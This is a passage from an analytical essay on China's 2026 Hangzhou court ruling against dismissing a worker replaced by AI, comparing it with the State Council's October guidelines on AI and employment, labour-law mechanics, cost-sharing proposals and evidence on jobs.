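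Xinhua's official English summary of the guidelines does not mention the ruling either. It places the guidelines in the context of the five-year employment plan and the spread of AI through the economy. By the end of 2025, more than 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI. EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) also omits the ruling. Journalists who mention Zhou's case in stories about the guidelines give readers useful background, but they are drawing the connection themselves.

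Press accounts have also made the ruling and the guidelines look more alike than they are. In May, Hale's TechRadar article *China says it is illegal for companies to fire humans* presented one city court's ruling as a national law against firing workers because AI could replace them. In October, EconoTimes reported that the General Office was asking companies in labour-intensive industries to limit how broadly and quickly they introduce AI, although the sentence in item 6 names nobody and most likely concerns officials. China did not ban AI layoffs in spring or tell employers how to comply in autumn, but someone who had read both stories could reasonably conclude that it did.

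### Whether the ruling prompted the guidelines

The human resources ministry announced on 27 January 2026, three months before the Hangzhou court published Zhou's case, that it was preparing a document on AI and jobs. The planned policy was already meant to address job losses. That day, investingLive's *China to roll out policy to manage AI job impact* (2026) described policies to manage disruption from AI while promoting job creation. Zuo's South China Morning Post report, *With AI in the driving seat*, similarly presented the planned policy as a way to reduce the pain that widespread use of AI would cause workers.

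Some of the wording is older still, since item 7 repeats two instructions from the State Council's "AI Plus" opinion of August 2025. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, proposals for dealing with job losses go back at least to the national legislature's annual session that year. One official suggested tax incentives, retraining, wage subsidies and possibly limits on automation in certain jobs. Liu Qingfeng, a legislator who founded the AI company iFlytek, wanted a dedicated insurance fund for people who lose their jobs to AI. The General Office later adopted retraining, but not the limits or the fund.

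China's largest employers had also warned a vice premier in 2025 about AI's potential effect on their workforces, and he was "shaken", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *China tries to balances AI push with job displacement fears*. That warning seems more likely to have prompted the cabinet's guidelines than a dispute over one man's compensation.

If any dismissal case helped to prompt the guidelines, Liu's fits the dates better than Zhou's. Beijing's labour bureau publicised Liu's case on 26 December 2025, a month before the ministry's announcement. But the "AI Plus" opinion came even earlier, and no published account names either case as a cause.

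The ruling could still have influenced what went into the document. The General Office dated the guidelines 16 October, so the drafters had more than five months to read about Zhou. In item 6 they encouraged companies to help affected workers change jobs, which loosely resembles the court's advice to train and reassign staff. But the guidelines do not include the court's suggestions about fair offers and commuting costs. The most distinctive idea in item 6, the unemployment buffer period, is not in the court's advice either, but Jiangsu had used that term in September. On the published evidence, the drafters are more likely to have borrowed from Jiangsu than from the Hangzhou judges.

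### One policy or an old statute

The best evidence of a shared policy is a general statement that the Hangzhou court published with the case. The court wrote that AI "should be applied to liberating labour, promoting employment and improving people's livelihood", according to The Star. It added that labour law allows employers to upgrade their technology, but that workers' legitimate rights also need protection.

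In the opening part of the guidelines, the General Office similarly called for inclusive development that combines technological progress and industrial upgrading with more employment and better livelihoods. In item 14, it called for using the gains from AI to protect employment and improve livelihoods. Both bodies therefore accept that companies will adopt AI and insist that workers should benefit.

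This similarity doesn't prove much, because employment and livelihoods are standard themes in Chinese official writing and both bodies could have taken them from the same place. The government work report in March had called for better measures to promote employment in response to AI, according to the Xinhua story on the Hangzhou government's website. The court would therefore already have known that the subject mattered when it chose cases to publish the following month.

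The New York Times article in The Star goes further, presenting three rulings for displaced workers as an early glimpse of the government's response to public anxiety. A caption describes Chinese courts as "being enlisted to shield workers". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the newspaper that the government pays close attention to what people say online and feels it has to respond. Ruby Scanlon of the Center for a New American Security saw growing official interest in creating a backstop for employees. The headline of the Japanese edition, Toyo Keizai's *AI大国を目指す中国が｢AIリストラ｣を許さない理由* (2026), refers to the government's will as seen in the court's judgment.

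The rival reading is that the judges simply applied an old statute to new facts. PC Gamer says the decision was about whether the company had used existing employment law correctly. Dao Insights' *Bye bye bots*, an article for readers who do business in China, tells companies that any restructuring around automation must comply with existing labour protections.

Which reading is right depends on whether "enlisted" refers to the judgment or to the publicity. If it means that judges ruled for Zhou because the government wanted workers to win, the evidence is weak. The arbitration panel had already found for him by August 2025, when the company sued, and the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinion that same month. Courts in Jilin and Suzhou had rejected similar arguments from employers in disputes that did not involve AI. Zhou's employer had also made him a bad offer, so it would probably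 have lost in any year since the statute took effect. Arbitrators in Guangzhou ruled against Wei, which is hard to explain if the authorities had got all judges and arbitrators to favor workers.

If "enlisted" refers to the publicity, the New York Times reading is much more convincing. The judges did not need a statement on the purpose of AI to settle a dispute over severance, and the court did not have to release the case just before International Workers' Day. Swezey reports that the court also cited Zhou's case in a separate statement that companies cannot unilaterally cut pay or lay people off because of technological progress. This went well beyond informing the two parties of the outcome. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so they probably consider its priorities when choosing which cases to promote.

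No published account describes an instruction to the Hangzhou court, however, and a court can support a policy without one. The government also wants AI to spread, so the ruling and the guidelines are not parts of a single campaign against automation. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinion promotes faster adoption of AI in virtually every industry up to 2035, and the Hangzhou court presented its batch of cases as protecting AI companies as well as workers. Sheehan described a tension between an all-out push to spread AI and the wish that it not affect any jobs.

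### How a news story became a "State Council report"

In May, months before the guidelines came out, some readers mistakenly connected the State Council with Zhou's case because of a Xinhua news story.

PC Gamer first reports, accurately, that the State Council had published "a state media report" through its Information Office, the government's press office. A few paragraphs later, the article calls it "the Chinese State Council's report" and claims it says that the case established the legal principle that replacing a worker with AI does not automatically justify ending the contract. The article thus presents the principle as the view of China's cabinet.

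In the version of the Xinhua story on the Hangzhou government's website, the principle comes from Wang Xuyang, a lawyer at the Zhejiang Xingjing law firm, who was commenting on what the ruling had clarified. Wang was not speaking for the State Council or the court, and Zhou's own lawyer was Jiang Xiaotong. Wang's comment summarizes the ruling fairly, but it has no more official force than any other lawyer's opinion.

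Chinese government websites often carry Xinhua stories. The State Council's English site, for example, published the agency's summary of the October guidelines and credited Xinhua. Even that summary is only a news report about a State Council document, which has a number, a list of addressees, and the General Office's name and a date at the end. The story about Zhou had none of these because there was no State Council document to report.

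The mistake matters more now than it did in May. Someone who remembers a "State Council report" on AI dismissals could easily confuse it with the State Council's October guidelines on AI and jobs. A worker who then told an arbitrator that the State Council had declared AI dismissals unlawful would be wrong.

### Notice, retraining, pay and sanctions

Even if the ruling and the guidelines serve a common policy, they give a worker very different things.

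| | The ruling and the statute behind it | The October guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days before a dismissal under Article 40(3), or an extra month's pay | Encouragement to tell affected workers early, with no set period |
| Retraining | Advice from the court to employers | Encouragement to employers, plus public training |
| Pay in a new post | A 40 per cent cut made the company's offer unreasonable | No standard |
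| Sanction | Reinstatement or double compensation | None |

The guidelines could improve on the statute most by giving workers earlier notice. Under Article 40(3), an employer gives notice once it has decided to dismiss someone. In item 6, the General Office encourages companies to inform workers during the rollout of AI, which could be many months earlier. This would have helped Zhou, who, according to Sixth Tone, heard the real reason for his demotion only during the arbitration. He could have asked for training or looked for another job while he still had a salary.

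The court and the General Office both favoured retraining, but the court looked to employers to provide it, while the General Office relied mostly on public programmes. The court only advised employers to train people before moving them, but an AI-generated summary that Caixin Global attached to Chen and Qin's article states that firms "must retrain or reasonably reassign workers". In item 9, the General Office encouraged young people, migrant workers and the unemployed, among others, to join AI training projects. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not name people who are about to lose their jobs. The court's advice would be more useful to them if employers followed it.

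The guidelines' measures on pay are limited and mainly concern people whose skills are in demand. Under Item 15, which covers income, officials are to guide companies towards pay systems suited to people who work in AI, better incentives for highly qualified specialists, and minimum pay benchmarks for skilled workers. These measures do not help a quality checker whose employer offers him 15,000 yuan instead of 25,000. His protection comes entirely from the Labour Contract Law and the way courts apply it.

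The difference in sanctions affects everything else in the table. In *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, Zhang and Fan (2026) report for Caixin that the General Office is urging employers to give advance notice and help workers find new jobs. Employers can decline to do so without penalty, but the ruling requires Zhou's employer to pay Zhou.

### Whether a buffer period contradicts the ruling

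The Hangzhou court held that replacing Zhou with AI did not justify his dismissal. A few months later, the General Office encouraged companies to prepare for unemployment caused by AI. A worker could reasonably ask why an unemployment buffer period is needed if the employer was not allowed to dismiss them.

Computing's *AI is no longer a cost-cutting solution in China* repeats Judge Shi Guoqiang's doubt that AI can really replace people, but the court's reported findings do not rest on that doubt, and they allow for the possibility that a job could disappear. If the ruling did depend on Shi's view, the contradiction with the guidelines would be serious, because the General Office plainly assumed that some replacement would happen. Item 6 is about slowing its effects.

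A contract can still end lawfully after AI has taken over the work, through a settlement, the expiry of a fixed term or economic layoffs under Article 41. A buffer period could come before any of these, or it could end without a dismissal if the worker uses the time to train for another post in the company. This reading makes the ruling and the guidelines consistent. It is the natural reading because the General Office cannot have meant to encourage companies to break a statute that it has no power to change.

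An employer could still misuse the buffer period. Suppose a company gives a worker three months on full pay, calls it a buffer period, and then dismisses her under Article 40(3). The company may well believe that following the national guidelines makes the dismissal lawful. Under the Hangzhou reasoning it does not, because the change is still the company's own decision rather than an outside event. The early notice might even hurt the company in court, as written proof that management had planned the change.

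A more lenient court might take a well-run buffer period into account. The Shanghai judges who ruled against Gui gave weight to his employer's good faith in negotiating, and a buffer period with training and a real offer of another post would be good evidence of that. So the guidelines might affect a judgment indirectly, by changing what employers do before they get to court.

Signing an agreement for a buffer period can also weaken a worker's legal position. If the company presents the period as an agreement to end the contract in three months, a worker who signs may have agreed to leave. She would normally still receive ordinary severance, because the company proposed ending the contract, but she would have a much weaker claim to double compensation or to her old job. A worker in Zhou's position could lose more than three months' wages by signing.

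### A firm that wants to replace 45 call-centre workers

Suppose a profitable firm with 200 employees wants to replace the 45 people who answer its customers' calls with an AI system. Each earns 8,000 yuan a month and has worked there for exactly four years, so ordinary severance is 32,000 yuan per person.

The firm's worst option is to send 45 separate dismissal notices under Article 40(3). It would be in the same position as Zhou's employer, because it chose the system itself and could keep paying people to answer the phone. If all 45 sued and won double compensation, the firm would owe 2.88 million yuan instead of 1.44 million, and some might ask for their jobs back.

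Article 41 suits this firm better, because 45 people is well above the minimum of 20. A profitable company can't cite serious business difficulties, so it would have to rely on major technological innovation or a change in how it operates. It is unclear whether an AI answering service is enough.

It would also have to change employees' contracts first and show that it still needed to cut staff. Suppose it finds 12 posts at the same pay, some handling complaints the system can't resolve and others checking the system's answers, and 12 people accept them. The firm then completes the required consultation and reporting for the remaining 33 and pays them a total of 1.056 million yuan in severance. If it skips the consultation, the workers can challenge the layoffs in court.

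The guidelines add voluntary steps before this. The firm could tell the call-centre staff about the system when testing starts, and keep the remaining 33 on full pay for a buffer period of three more months while they look for work. That would cost 792,000 yuan, though the firm would still have people to answer calls if the system failed. Double compensation costs an extra 32,000 yuan per worker, so the buffer period would cost about as much as losing 25 lawsuits. A firm concerned only with money will probably not offer one, and its workers could not sue it for refusing.

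Officials might have little to do before the layoffs. The firm would probably not need a permit for the system, so officials would not assess the employment risk as part of a permit review. Under item 7, they could still assess the risk "in light of actual conditions", but the guidelines do not require the firm to tell them about the system. The loss of 33 jobs is also probably too small to trigger a plan against large-scale unemployment. After the layoffs, the workers could ask the local authorities for careers advice and training, and claim unemployment insurance if they qualified.

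Transferring more people could make it harder for the firm to lay off the rest. With 25 transfers, it would still have 20 people to lay off and could use Article 41. With 26, only 19 would be left, which is fewer than 20 people and less than 10 per cent of the workforce. On the natural reading of the statute, Article 41 would no longer apply. The firm would then need each of the 19 to agree to leave or have to wait for their contracts to expire, and anyone who refused would have the same protection as Zhou. An employer that had taken the advice of both the court and the General Office would therefore have a reason to stop at 25 transfers.

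## Who should bear the cost of automation, and whom the rule protects

When a company uses AI to automate a worker's job, the law helps determine who bears the cost. If the company can dismiss the worker with ordinary severance, he bears most of it, in lost wages and the search for another job. If it can't, the company has to keep paying him, find him other work or persuade him to leave.

The courts only had to apply Article 40(3), but commentators have drawn a broader principle from the cases. According to the Hangzhou government's report, legal scholars argue that workers should not bear the costs of technological change alone. The Star reports that the Beijing arbitrators who ruled for Liu, the map data collector, similarly expected companies that benefit from technology to take on "social responsibilities".

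The argument is that the company should not pass the cost of automation to the worker, because the company chooses the technology and collects the gains, while the worker has no say and loses his income. This goes further than the scholars' principle, under which the two sides could share the cost.

### Whether the company chooses and gains

A company whose rivals have all adopted AI may have little choice but to follow, but it knows about the new system months before the worker does, decides when to switch over, and can train him while he is still on the payroll. That is a good reason to make it pay for notice, training and an honest attempt at reassignment, but a weaker reason to make it employ him indefinitely.

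The government has also influenced companies' decisions to adopt AI. In the Associated Press report *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, Chan and Fu (2026) quote Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who says the government is "really into diffusing AI across the economy". If the state wants companies to adopt AI faster than they otherwise would, taxpayers arguably owe displaced workers something too.

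The company doesn't always keep the gains, either. Once its rivals have the same software, competition may force it to pass the savings on to customers. The AI supplier may also take a large share of the gains. In *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a Peking University review of research on AI and inequality, Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) describe a model by Athey and Morton in which a supplier with market power can capture its customers' productivity gains through fees.

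Some companies regret automating. Chen Bing and Ni Lebing (2026) give the example of Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company, in *AI技术过度应用如何冲击就业*, a column for the business news outlet Yicai. In 2024, Klarna's AI customer service handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, the work of about 700 full-time staff, and the company expected to save about $40 million a year. In 2025, its chief executive admitted that service had suffered, and the company started recruiting people again.

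This doesn't help the employer's argument, though, because if the company is no better off, the worker has lost his job for nothing. Yicai Global reports that Wei Qijia, a government economic researcher, has suggested regulating such cases to curb unnecessary displacement that brings no corresponding social benefit. Wei's test would distinguish useful automation from wasteful automation, whereas under the Hangzhou reasoning the company loses even if the software works well.

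The claim that the worker suffers a serious loss is much easier to defend. Zhou won three times, and his award was worth about ten and a half months of his old salary. By October 2026 he had been out of the job for about 21 months, so the award may have covered only half of his lost wages up to then. If he also received the company's original offer, which no report confirms, the two sums come to nearly 23 months' pay, enough to cover all of them.

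Zhang Jie, the Renmin University economist, told Beijing Daily that there was no need to magnify anxiety about AI, because the government can manage the pace of change and growing sectors such as tourism and modern services can make up for lost jobs. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also expects new jobs to appear, but points out in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (2024) that they usually don't go to the people who lost the old ones, and may not even go to the same generation. Both could be right, in which case the employment figures would look healthy even though many displaced workers never recovered.

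Zhou's corrections had helped improve the models that replaced him, which gave him a further claim that the usual argument leaves out. Wang Tianyu, a legal scholar at the same academy, wants the law to recognise such contributions. In *AI工作“搭子”来了，劳动保护规则如何更新？* (Workers' Daily, 2026), he proposes keeping a traceable record of each task that a worker completes with AI, which could support rights such as a share of the income. Employers and workers would probably keep disputing what the records proved. Still, Zhou's contribution seems a better basis for his claim than the company's freedom to choose whether to adopt AI, because it would hold even if competition had forced the company to do so.

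Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, thinks AI may inevitably displace some people and that companies must then offer reasonable reassignment and adequate compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's report. A company that had done both could presumably let the worker go. The Hangzhou court's reasoning is stricter and would not allow this, at least under Article 40(3). The argument that a company should bear the cost because it chooses to automate and gains from it supports Pan's position quite well, but the court's stricter rule has to rest on the statute too.

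### How employers might avoid the cost

A rule that makes dismissal expensive also makes hiring riskier. An employer that expects AI to take over a job in two years may decide not to fill it now. Wang Yan and Wu Yijun (2026), in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*, warn that this may make sense for each company, but if many do it at once, young people lose the jobs where they would have gained experience.

The objection is right about the incentive, but employers have also cut junior hiring where no such rule exists. A study of US payroll records by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Li Lixing and Wang Anqi cite, found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 13 per cent in relative terms, while employment of more experienced workers held steady or grew. American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason, as Tolomia notes, so fear of being unable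 to dismiss recruits later can't explain much of that fall. The Chinese rule might make a similar decline in China worse, but it would not be the main cause.

Companies may also adopt AI more slowly, which would leave customers waiting longer for cheaper or better services. But a company that cannot easily dismiss its staff has more reason to buy tools that help them. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi argue that where wage rules, unions and internal promotion systems limit an employer's power to rearrange jobs, the employer is more likely to introduce AI as an aid to workers. Cai wants law and policy to encourage this too. He argues in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025) that replacing labour should not be the motive for developing AI, and that using less labour is not the only way to raise productivity.

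Employers may stop citing AI when they dismiss workers. Tolomia observes that a company that blames AI for a dismissal now relies on an argument Chinese courts have rejected. Its lawyers will probably advise it to give another reason. That may help less than they hope, because the employer must still prove whatever reason it gives. Workers' Daily describes a restaurant company in Jiangsu whose automated system deducted points from a server surnamed Zhang for problems such as expired tofu skin, then started his dismissal when his score fell below zero. A district court in Suzhou held that the system could not replace the employer's duty to check the facts and hear Zhang's side, and awarded him more than 27,000 yuan.

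An employer can still get away with giving a false reason if the worker believes it and never sues. Ban Xiaohui, an associate professor at Wuhan University, told Workers' Daily that people should have a right to an explanation when an employer uses an automated decision to demote or dismiss them. Such a right would help Zhang more than Zhou, because a manager can replace someone with AI without using an AI system to decide whom to dismiss.

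### Spreading the cost through insurance

Cai thinks the state should bear more of the cost. He argues that displacement by AI has strong externalities, meaning effects on people who had no part in the decision. He calls for universal welfare that doesn't depend on identifying who deserves it. Liu Enzhi, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, similarly told Yicai Global that social security should give affected workers a stable income while they change jobs.

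The case for pooling is clearest with small employers. Take 100 firms that each have a one in 20 chance of owing a displaced worker 150,000 yuan. On average five will have to pay, and the bill could ruin some of them. If all 100 contribute to a fund, each pays 7,500 yuan, and workers get their money even if their employers go bankrupt.

But firms choose whether to replace people with AI. If every firm pays the same 7,500 yuan, those that keep their staff subsidise those that don't, which makes replacement cheaper. The employer's choice is therefore a strong reason to charge more to companies that replace more people.

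Wang Yan and Wu Yijun suggest exploring a levy along these lines for companies that use AI to replace workers on a large scale. The government would look at changes in profits, value added and total wages, rather than simply count AI agents, and would reward companies that moved staff to other posts. The money would go to unemployment benefits, training and pensions. Pension insurance depends on contributions from wages, so it will come under strain if profits grow much faster than pay. The main difficulty would be measuring how far AI had replaced workers, because a company's wage bill can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

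Some theoretical work supports a levy. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi describe a simulation by Sun Haoning and colleagues in which a tax on AI services, combined with transfers to households, balanced efficiency and fairness better than restricting automation or subsidising employment. *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* (Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li, 2026) favours gradually shortening statutory working hours instead. In its model, AI's ability to learn by itself increases the expected job losses. These results depend heavily on how much human work the researchers assume AI can take over.

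A fund can't warn a particular worker or teach him a new job at his own company, so employers should keep some responsibility for doing this. But insurance with a levy on the employers responsible looks like a better way to cover the cost of automation across the economy than the dismissal rule, mainly because so many people fall outside the rule.

### Who can use the rule

Zhou could use the rule because his employer ended his employment contract without his agreement while it was still in force. Employees with open-ended contracts are in the strongest position because their employer can't wait for the contract to expire.

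Even a permanent employee may get only ordinary severance if the company lays off enough people at once. Chan and Fu describe Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid him off with about 160 others. Chan and Fu do not give the legal ground, but a cut this large could qualify as an economic layoff under Article 41 if the company met the other conditions.

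More than 200 million people in China work in the gig economy, according to The Star. Couriers and freelancers who find work through a platform often have no employment contract with it, so the platform can offer them less work or lower rates without having to terminate a contract. Article 40(3) does not apply unless a worker persuades a court that the relationship amounts to employment. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, told Chan and Fu that pay in the industry had fallen by more than half over the years. Du has found extra work, at least for now, helping to train an AI model to translate.

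An agency worker is employed by the agency, not by the client that installed the AI. The client can usually let its agreement with the agency expire and send her back. Under the Labour Contract Law, the agency must then pay her at least the local minimum wage while she waits for another placement, which may be far less than she earned before. If the agency dismisses her, she can challenge the dismissal, but the agency can more truthfully say than Zhou's employer could that someone else chose to use AI.

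The rule protects a worker on a fixed-term contract only until the contract ends. If Zhou's contract had been due to expire in January 2025, the company could probably have replaced him lawfully by not renewing it. A graduate whom a company never hires has no contract and therefore no claim under the rule, even if the company is obviously using AI to do the job instead.

A worker who resigns usually gives up her severance, and the court has no dismissal to examine unless she can show that the resignation was not genuine. Chan and Fu report that Wang Zhicheng, a scriptwriter, chose to leave after his employer's parent company laid off about half of its 13 writers. He now makes picture books and doesn't present himself as a victim. But an employer that wants to shrink further saves money whenever someone resigns, so it has a reason to make staying unpleasant.

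Tu Jianmin's *化解“AI换人”焦虑，关键在高质量就业* (2026), a commentary in Hangzhou Daily, argues that the most vulnerable workers must not bear the costs of industrial change. The dismissal rule is poorly designed for that purpose, because it gives more protection to a supervisor earning 25,000 yuan a month than to a courier or an agency temp.

The rule could also leave more workers unprotected if employers respond by using more agency staff and shorter contracts. Companies were already shifting towards flexible workers. Liu Xing and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI raised flexible workers' share of companies' labour demand by 1.13 percentage points. Companies were using these cheaper workers, together with AI, to replace some low-paid, inexperienced full-time employees.

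### What is known about jobs and employers' behaviour

Workers still worry despite the court victories. In August 2026 Michigan Public carried an NPR report on Elowen Wu, an economics graduate who had used chatbots throughout her studies. When she began an internship at an AI start-up in June, she felt her AI skills were close to zero. She told NPR that legal protection was necessary but would take time to get right. Her main worry was competition for a limited number of jobs. The rulings do not address that problem, so her anxiety does not show that they have failed the people they cover.

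A worker with a job can be just as anxious. Workers' Daily's *'AI Employees' Are More Useful* describes a 32-year-old data developer surnamed Jiang, who had worked for nearly four years at a company in the finance industry. The company announced that it would dismiss half of his department in the second half of the year because AI could now do most of the work. Jiang might have a good legal claim if the company dismissed him individually, but he was learning AI skills, hoping to move to another post.

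Youth unemployment is high, though it fell in September and October. The rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was 15.3 per cent in March, according to Tolomia. Now財經台's *【中國經濟】9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026) puts it at 18 per cent in September, down 0.9 points from August. 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) gives 17.2 per cent for October, compared with 7.3 per cent for those aged 25 to 29 and 3.9 per cent for those aged 30 to 59.

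AI may be part of the reason, but these figures can't show how large a part. Cheng (2026), in *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, links the summer rise to graduates entering the labour market. The figures also don't show that the courts kept the rate low among older workers. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) reports that this rate had held at 3.9 per cent for four months, which is what one would expect if the ruling had made no difference.

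Research on how AI affects demand for labour in China is mixed. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi summarise a study by Hu Lianyi and colleagues, who combined online job advertisements with patent data and separated the effects of AI replacing tasks, assisting with them and creating new ones. Hu and colleagues estimate that AI added a net 1.137 million posts from 2016 to 2021, or 2.6 per cent of the new posts on recruitment platforms. That period ended before ChatGPT appeared, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effects of the kind of AI that replaced Zhou.

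In a later study, Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan analysed more than 5 million online advertisements for part-time work, posted between July 2022 and June 2023. They found that after ChatGPT's release, daily pay fell by an average of 19.9 per cent in the most exposed gig jobs, such as translation, writing, design and programming, mainly because employers wanted fewer people to do them. This is some of the most direct evidence from China that generative AI has hurt workers, and most of these workers could not use the Hangzhou rule.

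Neither study followed individual employees to see who lost a job. Job advertisements measure demand for new workers, and exposure measures show which jobs AI could affect, not whether a company has adopted it. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi caution against treating exposure estimates as the effect of actual adoption.

There appears to be no evidence that the ruling has changed employers' conduct. The research on job advertisements covers periods that ended well before April 2026, and the Peking University review, published that August, cites no study of the rulings' effects. The later judgments show only how courts behave, because employers had dismissed Liu, Zhou, Wei and Kang before the Hangzhou court publicised its decision.

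The remaining evidence is mostly impressions. Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, told the New York Times that people had become far more willing to use the law since the ruling. She is well placed to notice this, but she has an interest in saying it and gave no figures. Wu Bowen, a judge at the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court, told Workers' Daily that disputes involving AI were still a small share of labour cases but growing noticeably. That growth might come from the publicity or from companies using more AI. The earlier jump in Hangzhou's labour disputes doesn't help settle the question, because it happened in 2025 and covers disputes of every kind.

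A proper test of the ruling's effect would follow companies before and after April 2026, and compare jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it can't. Comparing Hangzhou with other cities would be less useful, because employers all over China could read about the case. Researchers would also need to count expired contracts, resignations and unfilled vacancies, because companies could dismiss fewer workers but still cut jobs in these other ways.
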